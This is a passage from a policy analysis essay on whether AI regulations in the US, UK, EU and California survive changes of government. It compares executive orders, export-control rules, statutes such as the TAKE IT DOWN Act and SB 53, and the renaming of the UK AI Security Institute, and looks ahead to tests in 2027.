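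Executive orders seem to follow a different pattern. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, analysed orders revoked between 1937 and 2013 and found that how long an order lasts depends on its own features and the later political climate. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation reports that orders issued during conflict between the branches last longer, apparently because presidents prepare them better and seek more agreement. Biden signed his AI order while Republicans held the House, but it did not outlast his presidency.

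*How long do policy changes matter?* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) compares more than 800 policies that passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points in American state referendums since 1900. With margins that small, whether a policy passed was close to luck. A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that failed. Freitas-Groff found no sign that policies win over their opponents. He attributes the lasting gap to people no longer paying attention, so that nobody reopens the question.

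AI policies may not get a quiet period, because frontier AI attracts more interest every year. Freitas-Groff found that policies persisted less when they attracted more interest. He also measured whether some version of a policy was still in place, which is little help in predicting whether a 10^26 threshold from 2025 will cover the right models in 2035.

### Trump's first AI orders

Donald Trump signed two main AI orders in his first term. The first, in February 2019, promoted American leadership in AI. The second, in December 2020, set principles for federal agencies' own use of AI and required them to publish inventories of those uses. Biden revoked many of Trump's orders but kept both of these. Congress wrote the inventory requirement into law in December 2022, and Biden's 2023 AI order built on the inventories. Agencies continued to follow the requirement after Trump returned to office.

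The two orders show that an executive order on AI can outlast a change of party. But neither required anything of private developers, so they are a poor guide to how a binding duty on frontier AI developers would fare.

### The diffusion rule and the chip controls

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, it would have required licences worldwide for certain advanced chips and imposed the first export controls on model weights. The weight controls applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had until May 15 to comply.

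On May 13 the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. The department said it would not enforce the rule until the repeal was complete, which ended it in practice.

Biden's earlier chip controls on China lasted longer. The department introduced them in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Trump kept the basic system but changed the details several times. In April 2025 his administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and in July it reversed that decision. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, and in January 2026 the department began reviewing licences for such sales case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. The largest changes therefore came within one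 presidency, and checking only whether the controls survived the change of government would miss how much they later loosened.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress has passed one notable statute on AI harms in this period. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, with heavier penalties when the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored it, teenage victims campaigned for it, and the House passed it 409–2. Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, and the removal duty took effect a year later.

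The bill had already survived a change of government before it became law. The Senate first passed it in December 2024, under Biden, but the House ran out of time, and the sponsors reintroduced it in the next Congress. It has been law under only one president. Repeal looks very unlikely after such a vote. Weak enforcement seems more likely, because the Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty and the president can now dismiss its members at will. The act has no provision on frontier AI.

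### Britain's institute changes its name

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour won the July 2024 election and kept both the institute and its name. The same government renamed it the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025.

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told the Commons that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing AI (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). Loss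 of control therefore stayed on the agenda, although the institute's name suggested a focus on spies and criminals.

The American institute dropped the word "safety" from its name four months later, after a change of president. Britain made nearly the same change without one, so the American renaming is weak evidence that new governments discard safety language for partisan reasons. Officials in both countries may have been responding to the same shift in mood, and British officials may also have been responding to Washington.

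### The record so far

| Policy | Frame | Legal form | Change in government | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's 2020 order on agencies' AI use | Public trust in government AI | Executive order, partly a statute from 2022 | To Biden in 2021, to Trump in 2025 | The inventories |
| Biden's reporting duty | National security | Executive order | Biden to Trump | Nothing |
| US institute, now CAISI | Safety, then national security | Voluntary agreements | Biden to Trump | Testing, under a new name |
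| Chip controls on China | National security | Agency rules | Biden to Trump | The basic system, later looser |
| AI diffusion rule | National security | Agency rule | Biden to Trump | Nothing in practice |
| FTC cases on false AI claims | Consumer protection | Enforcement of an old statute | Biden to Trump | The cases |
| FTC order against Rytr | Consumer protection | Settlement order | Biden to Trump | Nothing |
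| British institute | Safety, then national security | Government body without its own statute | Conservative to Labour | The institute, and its name for seven months |
| EU duties for frontier models | Consumer protection and direct risk | EU regulation | New Parliament and Commission in 2024 | All of them |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Child safety | Federal statute | None since signing | Untested |
| California's SB 53 | Direct risk | State statute | None since signing | Untested |

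The European case is only a partial test. Voters elected a new Parliament weeks after the old one approved the AI Act, but Ursula von der Leyen remained Commission president, and the EU has no single government that an election could replace. The Digital Omnibus later delayed other parts of the act but left the duties on frontier AI unchanged.

### Frame or form?

The type of argument made for a policy is, by itself, a poor guide to whether the policy survives a change of government. Security arguments supported both the reporting duty, which ended, and the testing agreements, which continued. Consumer-protection arguments supported the ordinary deception cases, which were brought under both parties, and the Rytr order, which the commission cancelled.

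Legal form alone does not explain which policies survived either. Trump's 2020 order and Biden's 2023 order were both executive orders, but only Trump's survived the next change of government. The diffusion rule and the controls on China are even more alike. The same department issued both under the same export powers, with the same kind of argument, and both faced the same new president. The diffusion rule was dropped within four months, while the controls on China are still in place.

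The more convincing explanation is whom the policies burdened. The diffusion rule restricted sales to most of the world, including friendly countries, and the reporting duty fell on American developers that the new administration wanted to help. The controls on China mainly hurt a rival. The pattern is imperfect, since Nvidia also lost sales and the controls did loosen, but it also fits the testing agreements, which put little burden on the companies. Legal form affects how hard a policy is to reverse, but opponents must also want to reverse it enough to make the effort.

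No American statute that imposes duties on frontier AI developers has been through a change of government, so the AI cases have not confirmed that statutes will last longer. That belief is reasonable, but it rests on the difficulty of repeal and on research into other subjects.

The choice of argument may still affect how long a policy lasts by steering advocates towards a particular legal form. Security arguments make executive action tempting, while protecting children from chatbots usually takes a statute. One small comparison also offers more direct evidence that child-safety policies last longer. The Federal Trade Commission finished stricter rules on children's online privacy in the same week of January 2025 as the diffusion rule, and the Republican leadership published them in April and let them take effect. The commissioners had approved them 5–0, however, so agreement between the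 parties may matter more than the subject.

### The tests in 2027

No child safety law about AI has yet been through a change of government, and neither has any American frontier AI law openly justified by the risk of catastrophe. Populist arguments have not produced a policy to test, because their main success was in blocking a policy.

The new Congress meets on January 3, and its Democratic majorities will gain power over investigations and spending (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). They could use the budget to protect CAISI, or try to deny money to the task force that Trump set up to sue states over their AI laws. But Trump keeps his veto (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*) and still controls the agencies, so for executive policies the change of government is only partial.

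A Congress that favors AI regulation could now preempt state frontier laws. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass early in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. He wrote this the morning after the election, and he assumes that Trump would sign. If he is right, parts of SB 53 might be preempted even as developers' duties grew. Durability is therefore better judged by whether developers must still publish a plan or report an incident, under state or federal law, than by whether a particular statute survives.

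Gavin Newsom's successor as governor of California takes office on January 4. The new governor cannot repeal SB 53 alone, but will choose who runs the emergency services office that receives its incident reports and will decide whether to sign any amendments. The attorney general, whom voters elect separately, decides whether to sue. The new administration will be in charge when the duties under Adam's Law begin in July. The TAKE IT DOWN Act and Trump's accord with the AI companies will not come under a new president until January 2029.
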